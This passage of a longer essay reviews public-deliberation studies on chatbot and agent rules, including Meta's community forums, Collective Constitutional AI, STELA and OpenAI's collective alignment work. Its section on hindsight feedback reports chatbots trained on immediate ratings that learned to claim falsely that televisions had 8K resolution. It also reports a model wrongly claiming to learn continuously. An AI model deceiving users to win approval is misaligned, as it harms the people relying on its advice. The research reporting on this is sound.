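Spain diverged from the other three countries on whether chatbots should be designed to be humanlike. The share of Spaniards who thought they should rose from 38 to 54 percent, while in Germany it fell from 42 to 40 percent and opposition grew. When the proposal specified that the user is informed, Spain had a significant positive net effect of 0.7, while the American effect of −0.3 was not significant. A company that averaged the four countries would have found little change and missed the shift in Spain.

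Only two of the 36 questions show a clear reversal of this kind, with significant net effects in opposite directions. The second is the German result on secret help with relationships, which came from the control group.

The proposal to let chatbots discuss offensive topics with informed users is almost a third such case. Brazilian participants became less supportive, with a net effect of −0.65, while American participants became slightly more supportive, though the American change was not significant. After deliberating, almost exactly half of Brazilian, Spanish and American participants supported the proposal, compared with 42 percent of Germans.

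### When "don't know" turns into support

A rise in support can come mostly from people forming an opinion for the first time, even when it looks like persuasion. The table compares German answers about whether information chatbots should be predictable and American answers about hidden memory.

| Answer | Germany, predictable information chatbots: before → after | United States, hidden memory: before → after |
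|---|---|---|
| In favour | 63.2% → 75.0% | 43.7% → 34.0% |
| In the middle | 12.3% → 12.5% | 10.2% → 10.3% |
| Against | 10.4% → 9.7% | 35.7% → 51.8% |
| Don't know | 14.1% → 2.7% | 10.4% → 3.9% |

German support rose by 11.8 points, while the share of people who didn't know fell by 11.4 points and opposition hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the new supporters previously had no opinion. Among Germans who gave an opinion, agreement rose only from 74 to 77 percent.

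The American figures cannot have come about this way, because opposition grew by 16.1 points and the drop in "don't know" answers could account for at most 6.5 of them. The rest must have come from people who had favoured hidden memory or taken a middle position. Among those with an opinion, support fell from 49 to 35 percent.

Neither column tracks individuals, so some people's changes of mind may have cancelled out others'. The German average also rose from 6.91 to 7.32, perhaps because some people who already agreed came to agree more strongly, or because people who had newly decided gave high ratings.

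Helping someone form an opinion is a good result for a forum. On chatbots it may be one of the most useful, since 19 percent of Germans initially had no view on edgy chatbots for amusement and 24 percent of Americans had none on whether an entertaining chatbot should stay in character. But it differs from changing someone's mind, so a company told that "support rose by 12 points" should ask how many people were opposed before and how many still are.

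### What participants learned

The organisers also tested participants' knowledge with five questions whose answers were in the briefing materials. Participants improved most on the question about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or present false statements as true. Correct answers rose from 40 to 60 percent in Germany and from 34 to 50 percent in the United States, but only from 25 to 33 percent in Brazil.

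Participants learned less about how the technology works. Even after the forum, fewer than half in any country chose the accurate definition of how chatbots work. Only 24 percent of Americans knew what kind of data developers use to train a language model.

Participants' views on hidden memory are still valid, because a person can judge whether a company should tell users what it remembers without knowing how training works, just as a patient can insist on giving consent before surgery without knowing how to perform it. Technical knowledge matters more for proposals about sources or bias, where people need some idea of what a developer could do.

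The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country during the study. Chang and colleagues attribute this to interest aroused by the invitation. Participants therefore had more direct experience of chatbots as well as the usual time, information and discussion, and some will have changed their minds after trying a chatbot rather than after hearing an argument.

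### From chatbots to agents

For the next forum on AI, in October 2024, the organisers turned to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. For example, an agent might book a flight that a chatbot would only suggest. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In their report on this second AI forum, Chang and colleagues count another 1,033 people in the control group.

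Each country again had its own sample. The samples averaged 177 participants, compared with 386 in 2023, so a change of the same size would be harder to distinguish from chance.

The agenda had 19 proposals instead of 38, which should have left more time for each. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the participants' main preferences. They preferred to actively choose whether an agent remembers their behaviour, instead of having memory on by default or being asked only once. They wanted agents to be open about the tasks they complete and to ask clarifying questions before producing something. They were less comfortable with an agent that finishes tasks on its own if the user can't see what it is doing.

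These preferences resemble the 2023 results, although none of the countries took part in that forum. This makes it less likely that only people in Europe and the Americas want notice and control. The results may also be similar partly because the organisers asked about notice and control both times.

The short accounts of this forum give no average ratings or net effects for individual proposals, so they show what participants preferred at the end but not how far deliberation had moved them. They also differ in emphasis. Meta reports that participants supported agents remembering earlier conversations "as long as" there is transparency and user control, which makes those safeguards a condition. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported it "especially if" the safeguards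 exist, which implies some support without them. CDDRL's account fits Meta's wording better, because it reports that participants rejected memory by default.

The Stanford release reports that participants favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. CDDRL adds that they wanted to be told when an agent picks up on these cues. A product team that read only the release could leave out this notice.

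The forums' findings on personalisation appear to differ between 2023 and 2024, but they don't necessarily conflict. In 2023, majorities in all four countries supported standardised replies that do not rely on the user's data or online activity. In 2024, participants preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. An agent can adapt to a user's region without reading her browsing history, for example by not assuming that a user in Turkey celebrates Thanksgiving.

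Opinions about loneliness did move in different directions in the two years. In 2023, more participants agreed after deliberating that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots, especially in Spain, where agreement rose by 11 points. In 2024, a similar statement about AI lost support. The countries and the technology under discussion also differed, so it is hard to know whether a year of experience with chatbots contributed to the change.

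### Two forums in November 2025

Stanford held a forum on agents in November 2025 with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The 503 participants came from India and the United States. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if there were privacy protections or the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

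Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also found that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries again preferred agents that adapt to their culture, but wanted the agents to ask about it instead of guessing from their location or language.

As with the 2024 forum, these two summaries contain no ratings from before and after the forum. They describe people as open to riskier tasks with safeguards, which could mean that discussion made participants more open. It could equally mean that participants rated a proposal with safeguards higher than one without, as participants in 2023 did with memory, and would have done so before the forum too.

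Meta held its own forum in the same month, on AI glasses and other wearable devices. Meta lists 550 participants from India and the United States. A report by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives before-and-after figures for the 319 Americans. It compares them with a control group only before the event, so the changes below may include some that would have happened without the forum.

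| Proposal, American participants | Average, before → after | Support, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide by themselves what to capture | 3.1 → 2.4 | 18% → 16% |
| The glasses work out what to capture but ask permission first | 5.6 → 5.6 | 41% → 46% |
| The user controls processing, and the glasses capture only on request | 7.9 → 8.6 | 73% → 86% |
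| Workplaces and schools decide how people use the glasses there | 6.5 → 7.8 | 63% → 80% |
| No rules for using the glasses in public | 4.2 → 3.2 | 36% → 24% |

Support for glasses that record on their own initiative fell by only two points, but opposition rose from 55 to 73 percent. Many of the new opponents had been undecided or in the middle. Some participants made an exception for people with disabilities, who might want the glasses to describe their surroundings without asking permission every time. Asking people to rate their own experience is unlikely to bring out that kind of point.

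Support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose from 59 to 68 percent, but "don't know" answers again fell, from 11 to 2 percent. Among people with an opinion, support rose only from 66 to 69 percent. Opposition fell by about one point, and the change in the average was too small to rule out chance.

The participants could also question a chatbot that the organisers had given only the briefing materials, and 57 percent did. They still learned little about how AI works. The share who knew what data developers use to train language models rose from 12 to 13 percent.

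The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies. Meta's list of its forums, updated in June 2026, ends with the two from November 2025. The list of AI deliberations in the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, a page for a July 2026 symposium, ends with the same two.

### A better opinion of AI

In every country with published figures, participants thought more highly of AI after deliberating. The Stanford report on wearables lists the share who believed AI has a positive impact on their lives.

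| Forum and country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023, Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023, Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023, United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024, India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024, Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024, Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024, South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
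| 2024, Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2025, United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Ten rises out of ten would be unlikely if people were answering at random. But the report gives no control-group figures for this question, and the rises could have several causes. Participants may have learned what AI can do for them. They may have tried it, as many did in 2023 and again in Turkey in 2024, where use rose from nearly 70 to 84 percent. Some may have viewed the subject more favorably after an enjoyable weekend, and a drop in "don't know" answers could again have contributed.

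A deliberative poll outside Meta's series found something similar. It asked people about using AI in public decisions on where to place refugees, whom to help find work and whom to release on parole. According to an abstract on the CDDRL page, participants became more supportive overall as they learned more. This study did have a control group. Fishkin and Siu, who also worked on Meta's forums, were among its authors.

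Over one weekend in 2023, participants became more positive about AI and also more opposed to hidden memory. Asking people whether they like a technology in general is therefore a poor guide to the rules they want for it.

The American figures also show that a forum's results can go out of date. Before deliberating, Americans who joined in 2025 were 12 points less positive than those who joined in 2023. Even after deliberating, the 2025 group was less positive than the 2023 group had been at the start. The comparison is rough because the groups contained different people, but public opinion may have changed more in two years than participants' opinions did over either weekend.

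### A survey with a similar answer

In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked more than a thousand people around the world about agents. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission before high-stakes actions, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if this makes them slower. Among people who use AI at work every day, 94 percent wanted a human to step in when the AI makes a mistake.

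These answers closely resemble the industry-wide forum's conclusion that users should approve an agent's riskier actions. If people give the same answer in a survey as they do after a weekend of briefings and discussion, a survey may be enough for a company with a question this simple.

However, CIP's agent survey probably falls somewhere between a first survey answer and a deliberative poll. CIP explains in *Democracy and AI* that it designs these surveys to bring out considered judgments by exposing people to trade-offs and disagreement, but its account of the agent survey mentions no briefing booklet, moderated small groups or sessions with experts. CIP also helped check the forum's briefing materials and gave the organisers its survey findings, so the two exercises were not independent.

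The result may also depend on which options people are given. CIP asked people to compare an agent that asks with one that doesn't. In Meta's forum on wearables, 46 percent of American participants supported glasses that ask permission, while 86 percent supported glasses that do nothing until the user tells them to. Recording a street differs from moving money, but people who prefer an agent that asks to one that doesn't might still prefer not to be interrupted at all.

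## Collective Constitutional AI and other rules written from public input

CIP's survey recorded what people want from agents but left it to companies to turn the answers into a product. In an earlier experiment, in 2023, CIP and Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a chatbot on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in detail, and Anthropic's 2023 blog post of the same name lists the judgement calls behind it.

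Anthropic already used a method called Constitutional AI to train its chatbot Claude. For each request in a large collection, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from a constitution. Anthropic uses these picks to train a preference model, much as other developers use choices made by people. Anthropic's own employees had written the constitution. CIP was drawn to the method because the public can read and discuss written principles, which is hard to do with thousands of choices between answers.

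### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to report discussing generative AI with friends or family in the past month and reading news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, some people submitted gibberish. Huang and colleagues doubt that the filter biased the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT neither read about it nor discuss it, so the sample probably leaned toward people interested in AI.

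Participants used a web page built around Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The published average of 34 votes per person seems to be the average per statement instead.

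CIP then moderated the statements by itself, leaving 275. It removed those that were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand. It also removed requests that training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the chatbot had no way to report anything. Today's agents can send emails, so a similar exercise for them might have to include that statement in the vote.

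Next, the organisers looked for groups of people who voted alike. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people with similar votes are close together, and a clustering method then divides the map. It found two groups. The organisers gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

**Group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree**

If there are more groups, the formula multiplies all their shares. Each share is an estimate based on the members who voted on the statement, and a pass lowers it just as a disagreement does. Here is an invented example with 800 people in group A and 200 in group B:

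| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should never insult users | 90% | 88% | 90% | 0.79 |
| The AI should say when it is unsure | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| The AI should never joke about religion | 95% | 45% | 85% | 0.43 |

The rule about religious jokes would beat the one about being unsure in a simple count of votes. But it comes last on group-aware consensus because fewer than half of the smaller group support it. This score is meant to stop a large group from imposing its rules on a small one.

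The organisers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each to pass. If everyone in one group agreed, 72 percent of the other was enough. The organisers chose this length because they knew that training worked with a document of that size, not because they had a theory of how much agreement a rule should have.

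The median score across all the statements was 0.70, and Huang and colleagues conclude that participants largely agreed on how chatbots should behave. Some of this agreement arose because the statements were so general, since few people would vote against an AI being respectful. Six of the seed statements were on more political questions, such as whether an AI should put marginalised communities first, protect even offensive speech or act in support of democracy, and none of the six is in the final constitution. Two of them, one ranking the common good above individual liberty and the other ranking liberty above the common good, failed because they did not have the support of both groups. The score is meant to exclude divisive rules, but a developer still has to decide what the chatbot will do when people disagree.

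Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. For example, ten statements about objectivity and bias became four principles. Merging keeps a popular idea from counting several times in training, but it also hides how many people had thought of it. Anthropic was not sure that merging was the right choice.

The training method needed instructions for choosing between two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A reasonably respectful answer can satisfy the original statement. The reworded principle adds a requirement that nobody had voted for, because it always favors the more respectful of two answers, even if both are respectful enough.

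### How the two constitutions differ

The full texts are in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58, and about half of their ideas overlap. The public one puts more weight on objectivity and balance, and over half of its principles describe a good answer instead of what to avoid.

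Anthropic's constitution borrows from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from other companies' rules. It has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies, and others about medical, legal and financial advice. Some of the principles written from public input are too vague to give much guidance, such as choosing the answer that is "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities".

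The public constitution's principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities is good evidence that it is worth asking the public. Anthropic's constitution has no close match, and no seed statement mentioned disability. The organisers wrote the principle by merging three statements that participants had submitted.

The overlap between the constitutions is harder to interpret. In its blog post, Anthropic cites a principle on human rights as an example of the public agreeing with its constitution. But that principle repeats a seed statement that the organisers had based on Anthropic's constitution. At least nine of the 21 seeds survive in the public constitution, whole or merged with other statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference because participants added so many statements of their own. Participants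 did vote for the seeds that survived, but agreeing to someone else's rule is weaker evidence of what people care about than proposing it themselves.

### What changed in the chatbot

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the requests and the number of training steps. The first versions were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for their earlier harmful replies. Anthropic fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight in training. Huang and colleagues call the finished versions the Public model and the Standard model.

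| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules did not make the model less able. For the last two rows, paid raters chatted with two models at once and chose the reply they preferred. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the gap in harmlessness as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. The paper's table also labels the harmlessness row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, so the safest conclusion is that raters hardly noticed a difference.

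The clearest change was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test that asks a model questions without enough information to answer them and checks whether it relies on a stereotype. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is bad with computers. The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model on all nine traits tested, including age, religion and disability. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small. The principle on accessibility may explain part of the improvement on disability. But a model trained to avoid taking sides may also be more likely to answer that it can't tell, which would lower its bias score without making it fairer in other ways.

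On political questions, both models answered more like liberal Americans than conservative ones, and the public constitution did not measurably change this. The Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People who hold strong opinions may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so training a model on the public's rules could make its answers less like the public's.

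The effect of the principles is clearer in individual replies. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it wasn't, while the Standard model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. But the Public model refused to write a very scary story about death, while the Standard model wrote one. The public constitution includes a rule to prefer the "least scary" response, though the people who voted for the statement behind it may have been thinking of threats rather than ghost stories.

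Another principle favours answers that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to improve continuously. The Standard model answered, more accurately, that it does not learn from conversations. Two of the researchers wrote such requests to bring out differences between the models, so these replies may not be typical.

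None of these tests directly measured whether the models followed their constitutions. The researchers also didn't ask the people who had written the rules whether they preferred the resulting chatbot. CIP called the experiment a success because the Public model was less biased than the Standard model and performed as well on the other tests. These comparisons are a reasonable test of whether public input does any damage, but they don't show whether participants got what they wanted.

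### Whether this was deliberation

Anthropic describes the exercise as "an online deliberation process" because it used Polis, which it calls a platform for deliberative processes. Governments and citizens around the world have used Polis. According to Huang and colleagues, an ordinary poll counts votes fairly, but the pollster writes the questions. On Polis, participants can also submit ideas for others to consider, so views can emerge that the organisers had not thought of, as the statements on disability show.

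Participants also had to vote on 30 statements before writing their own, so they saw a range of other people's views. But they could not ask why anyone held a view or answer objections. The web page had instructions and a list of frequently asked questions, but participants received no balanced briefing, heard no experts and held no live discussion. The organisers did not ask people to reconsider their votes, so there is no change of opinion to measure, and there was no control group.

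The public constitution is therefore closer to a collection of first survey answers about general rules, sorted by how widely people agreed with them, than to a considered judgment. Huang and colleagues come close to saying this when they suggest, as one possible improvement, letting participants deliberate with one another, which "could also yield a more reflective public voice".

Discussion probably makes little difference for some rules. It is hard to imagine a weekend of it persuading Americans that chatbots should endorse torture. Discussion would matter more where a rule has a drawback that people haven't noticed, as Meta's forum found with hidden memory. A participant who had seen the refusal to write a ghost story might have wanted an exception for fiction. Huang and colleagues also suggest showing participants how a chatbot would behave under a rule, which would cost much less than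 a forum and might catch the same problem.

Participants also judged each rule separately. One principle favours the answer most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", while others rule out promoting extreme beliefs or helping with unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues left the model to deal with such conflicts. Yankelovich would have said that the hard part of forming a judgment starts when rules conflict, because people have to decide what they would give up.

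### Discussing a chatbot's answers

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, started from conversations with a chatbot instead of general rules. It brought together 44 Americans for eight 90-minute video discussions. Each discussion included participants from only one of four groups: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The researchers chose these groups because developers seldom consult them, although biased chatbots may harm them most.

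Experts on hate speech first listed stereotypes about each group. The researchers then had a language model play both sides of conversations in which a user tried to provoke a chatbot into repeating them. They picked conversations that were neither harmless nor plainly offensive, because obvious cases would leave people little to discuss. Before the meeting, participants rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate the chatbot had been and gave their reasons. They then discussed each conversation with a moderator and privately rated the chatbot again.

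In one example, a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot tells him that he no longer counts as underprivileged because he has worked in the industry for five years. One participant said the chatbot should have told him that it couldn't judge his case and sent him to someone who could. Others worried that a wrong answer could discourage someone from pursuing higher education. A thumbs-down would have recorded that the answer was bad, but not these concerns or the suggested alternative.

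Two of the researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what people had said. Bergman and colleagues then sorted these rules by theme, along with the rules that developers had published for Claude, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and Meta's model Llama 2. The table gives the share of each set that falls under some of the themes.

| Theme | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
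|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual humility | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Developers wrote mostly about harm, while the participants wanted fair, useful answers that admitted uncertainty. The percentages are rough, because the sets are small and one rule can count under several themes. The participants had also spent the session looking at conversations about stereotypes, which would have made them think about impartiality. But participants on Polis, who hadn't looked at such conversations, also stressed impartiality more than Anthropic had, and agreement between two very different methods is stronger evidence than either result alone.

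Human rights, by contrast, were not a theme in the STELA rules. The public constitution includes them, but the principle Anthropic cites started as a seed statement. People seem glad to endorse human rights when offered them as a rule, but may not think of them when looking at a chatbot's answer.

STELA involved more exchange than the Polis exercise, though Bergman and colleagues say it was not fully deliberative because they did not ask participants to reach a consensus. Deliberative polls don't ask for one either. A more important difference is that participants never voted on the rules. A rule went into the set even if only one of the two researchers had found it in the discussion, so it might reflect one person's opinion.

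The two rounds of ratings could have shown how discussion changes people's reactions to particular answers, which deliberative polls do not measure. But Bergman and colleagues focus on the rules and do not report how much the ratings changed. They also do not report training a model on the rules the study produced, and they leave open whether such rules would reduce harm more than a developer's own.

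### Ranking answers to revise a rulebook

OpenAI wanted to find out where people disagreed with its existing rulebook, the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), published in February, reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes. For *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), published that August, the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

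Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

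Factors other than support for the rulebook could have affected the 80 percent figure. OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may share people's tastes regardless of the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the document. OpenAI also chose the requests, and a different selection could have produced a different figure.

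OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings, proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and proposed changes, and a model checked these against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a chatbot to treat an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not go back to the participants in either approach to ask whether they supported the proposed rules.

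OpenAI's staff made the final decisions. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, they clarified that ChatGPT may write political content on any topic for a broad audience. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the same study, gives the old and new wording. The old rule already allowed persuasive political content in general, so the revision mostly made explicit that this includes content about a particular politician, party or campaign.

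Both summaries report that OpenAI did not adopt two requests that had considerable support. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because it could enable large-scale political targeting. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed this until it had done more work on safeguards.

These participants judged particular answers, as people do when they press a thumbs-up, but they also had to give reasons, so their rankings fall between reactive signals and considered judgments. OpenAI acknowledges that the participants did not weigh one principle against another. Someone could approve of erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. OpenAI concludes that future studies need to give people more context and more time to deliberate. In *Our approach to the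 Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

In this study, the deliberation took place among OpenAI's staff, who weighed people's preferences against safety risks and practical limits. The participants heard none of those arguments. The reasons for refusing tailored political content may well be good, but a company that asks people for their views without giving them the arguments can always dismiss their answers as poorly informed. If OpenAI had explained its worry about political targeting to the participants and asked again, it would have learned whether they still disagreed.

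## Studies that compare immediate and reflective judgments

OpenAI's study would have come close to directly testing whether considered judgments about chatbots differ from quick reactions if its participants had discussed the answers and ranked them again. A full test would also need a control group to rank the same answers twice without discussion. DeepMind's STELA study collected ratings before and after discussion but did not report how much they changed. Other studies vary only one or two of the differences between a quick rating and a forum's considered judgment, such as what people know or what they are judging.

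### Rating advice after learning how it turned out

Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of a chat is predicting whether the product will suit her, and her prediction depends partly on what the chatbot has just told her. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared such ratings with hindsight feedback, which people give after they learn the outcome.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as 1 if it meets the customer's requirement at the lowest available price, and −1 if it doesn't meet the requirement. Buying nothing scores 0. If a chatbot falsely claims that one of the televisions has 8K, and the customer is 90 percent sure the claim is true, she expects a benefit of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it.

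| | Benefit she expects | Benefit she gets |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot makes the false claim and she buys | 0.8 | −1 |
| The chatbot tells the truth and she buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on her rating will favour the false claim if the rating reflects what she expects, and the truth if it reflects what she gets.

Liang and colleagues simulated customers because waiting for real ones to regret their purchases would be slow and sometimes harmful. A language model played the customer, talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. In the hindsight version, it was then told whether the product met the customer's needs before it judged which of two conversations had served the customer better. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons for each kind of task. When the simulated customer judged immediately, its satisfaction rose during training while its benefit fell. One chatbot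 trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a shopping task with a product requirement, such as 8K resolution. They asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

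| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, even though people who used one of them would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. That chatbot's ratings fell because its users discovered that its advice was bad. Users of the other chatbot also rated it twice, and their average rating hardly changed, so being asked again or learning the outcome does not lower ratings by itself.

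Of the five differences, only information changes here. The same people judged the same service a short time later, and they didn't discuss it with anyone. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of information unusually well. But it also made hindsight as useful as it could be, because one fact settled whether the advice was good, and the chatbot had that fact all along. When a chatbot recommends a train that then breaks down, hindsight may make the user blame good advice for bad luck. And no single fact can settle some questions, such as whether a chatbot should use old conversations without saying so.

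### Two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, looked for the same effect in ordinary life. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations about subjects such as homework, shopping and travel. If they later opened an email that seemed related to a conversation, the extension showed them the conversation and asked them to rate it again. The study collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

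Participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, and trust fell in 32 of them. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it to colleagues, one of whom pointed out that the policy had been repealed. But a participant who had discussed a school project with a chatbot raised his ratings of the chatbot's relevance and accuracy after reading several papers.

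Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether people would still give an answer a thumbs-up later, since they judged real answers to their own questions. But it is very weak evidence. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly, with a p-value of 0.045, and testing five independent measures gives a better than one-in-five chance of at least one such result by luck. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the result was not significant, presumably because a few people made most of the changes. The study also had no comparison group to show how many ratings would have fallen by chance.

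People sometimes change their preferences even when they learn nothing new. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember, participants chose which of two answers they would rather receive and said how strongly they preferred it. Ten of them came back three days later and chose between the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. When they had called an answer only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers excluded slight preferences when testing models. Converse's respondents were inconsistent in much the same way. A study of chatbot ratings before and after discussion should therefore record how strongly people hold their preferences.

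### What people say matters and what they reward

People may seem to want one thing in general and reward another in practice, even without new information or time to reflect. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023. The 1,396 people in their analysis first rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI's answers, including accuracy, safety and creativity. They then wrote messages to several models at once and rated each reply from 1 to 100. Because the same people judged both general qualities and particular answers, the study mainly tests the first of the five differences, what the person judges.

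Length had the strongest link with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Among replies to the same message, one that was longer by a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) scored about 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings also went with higher scores. Cautious phrasing made almost no difference, though participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

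People who gave one of the seven qualities a higher priority did not reliably favor answers with the textual feature that the researchers had chosen to represent it. For safety, the researchers counted cautious phrases, but answers with more of these phrases did not seem any safer to participants. The count was therefore a poor measure of what participants meant by safety, and the result does not show that people say they want safety and then ignore it.

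When Chen and colleagues replaced the textual features with other participants' opinions of each model, people's priorities did predict their ratings. For each standard deviation by which someone ranked a quality above the others, the extra rating they gave to models that others saw as strong on it grew by about 0.9 points, compared with less than 0.1 with textual features. The researchers added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, so it needs repeating on new data. But it suggests that some apparent conflicts between what people say and what they click come from the researcher's choice of measure.

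Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, but their general priorities did not predict how much credit they gave. Asking members of a forum whether chatbots should be "helpful" may therefore reveal little about which answers they would choose. Their views on whether a chatbot should stop after answering or go on to offer three related tips might match their choices better.

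### Rules drawn from reasons and rules drawn from choices

If people explain their choices, a developer has less to guess. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase this in English. A longer reply says that the chatbot is there to help and asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The rater preferred the longer reply, explaining that the short one seemed snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude instead that people like detail.

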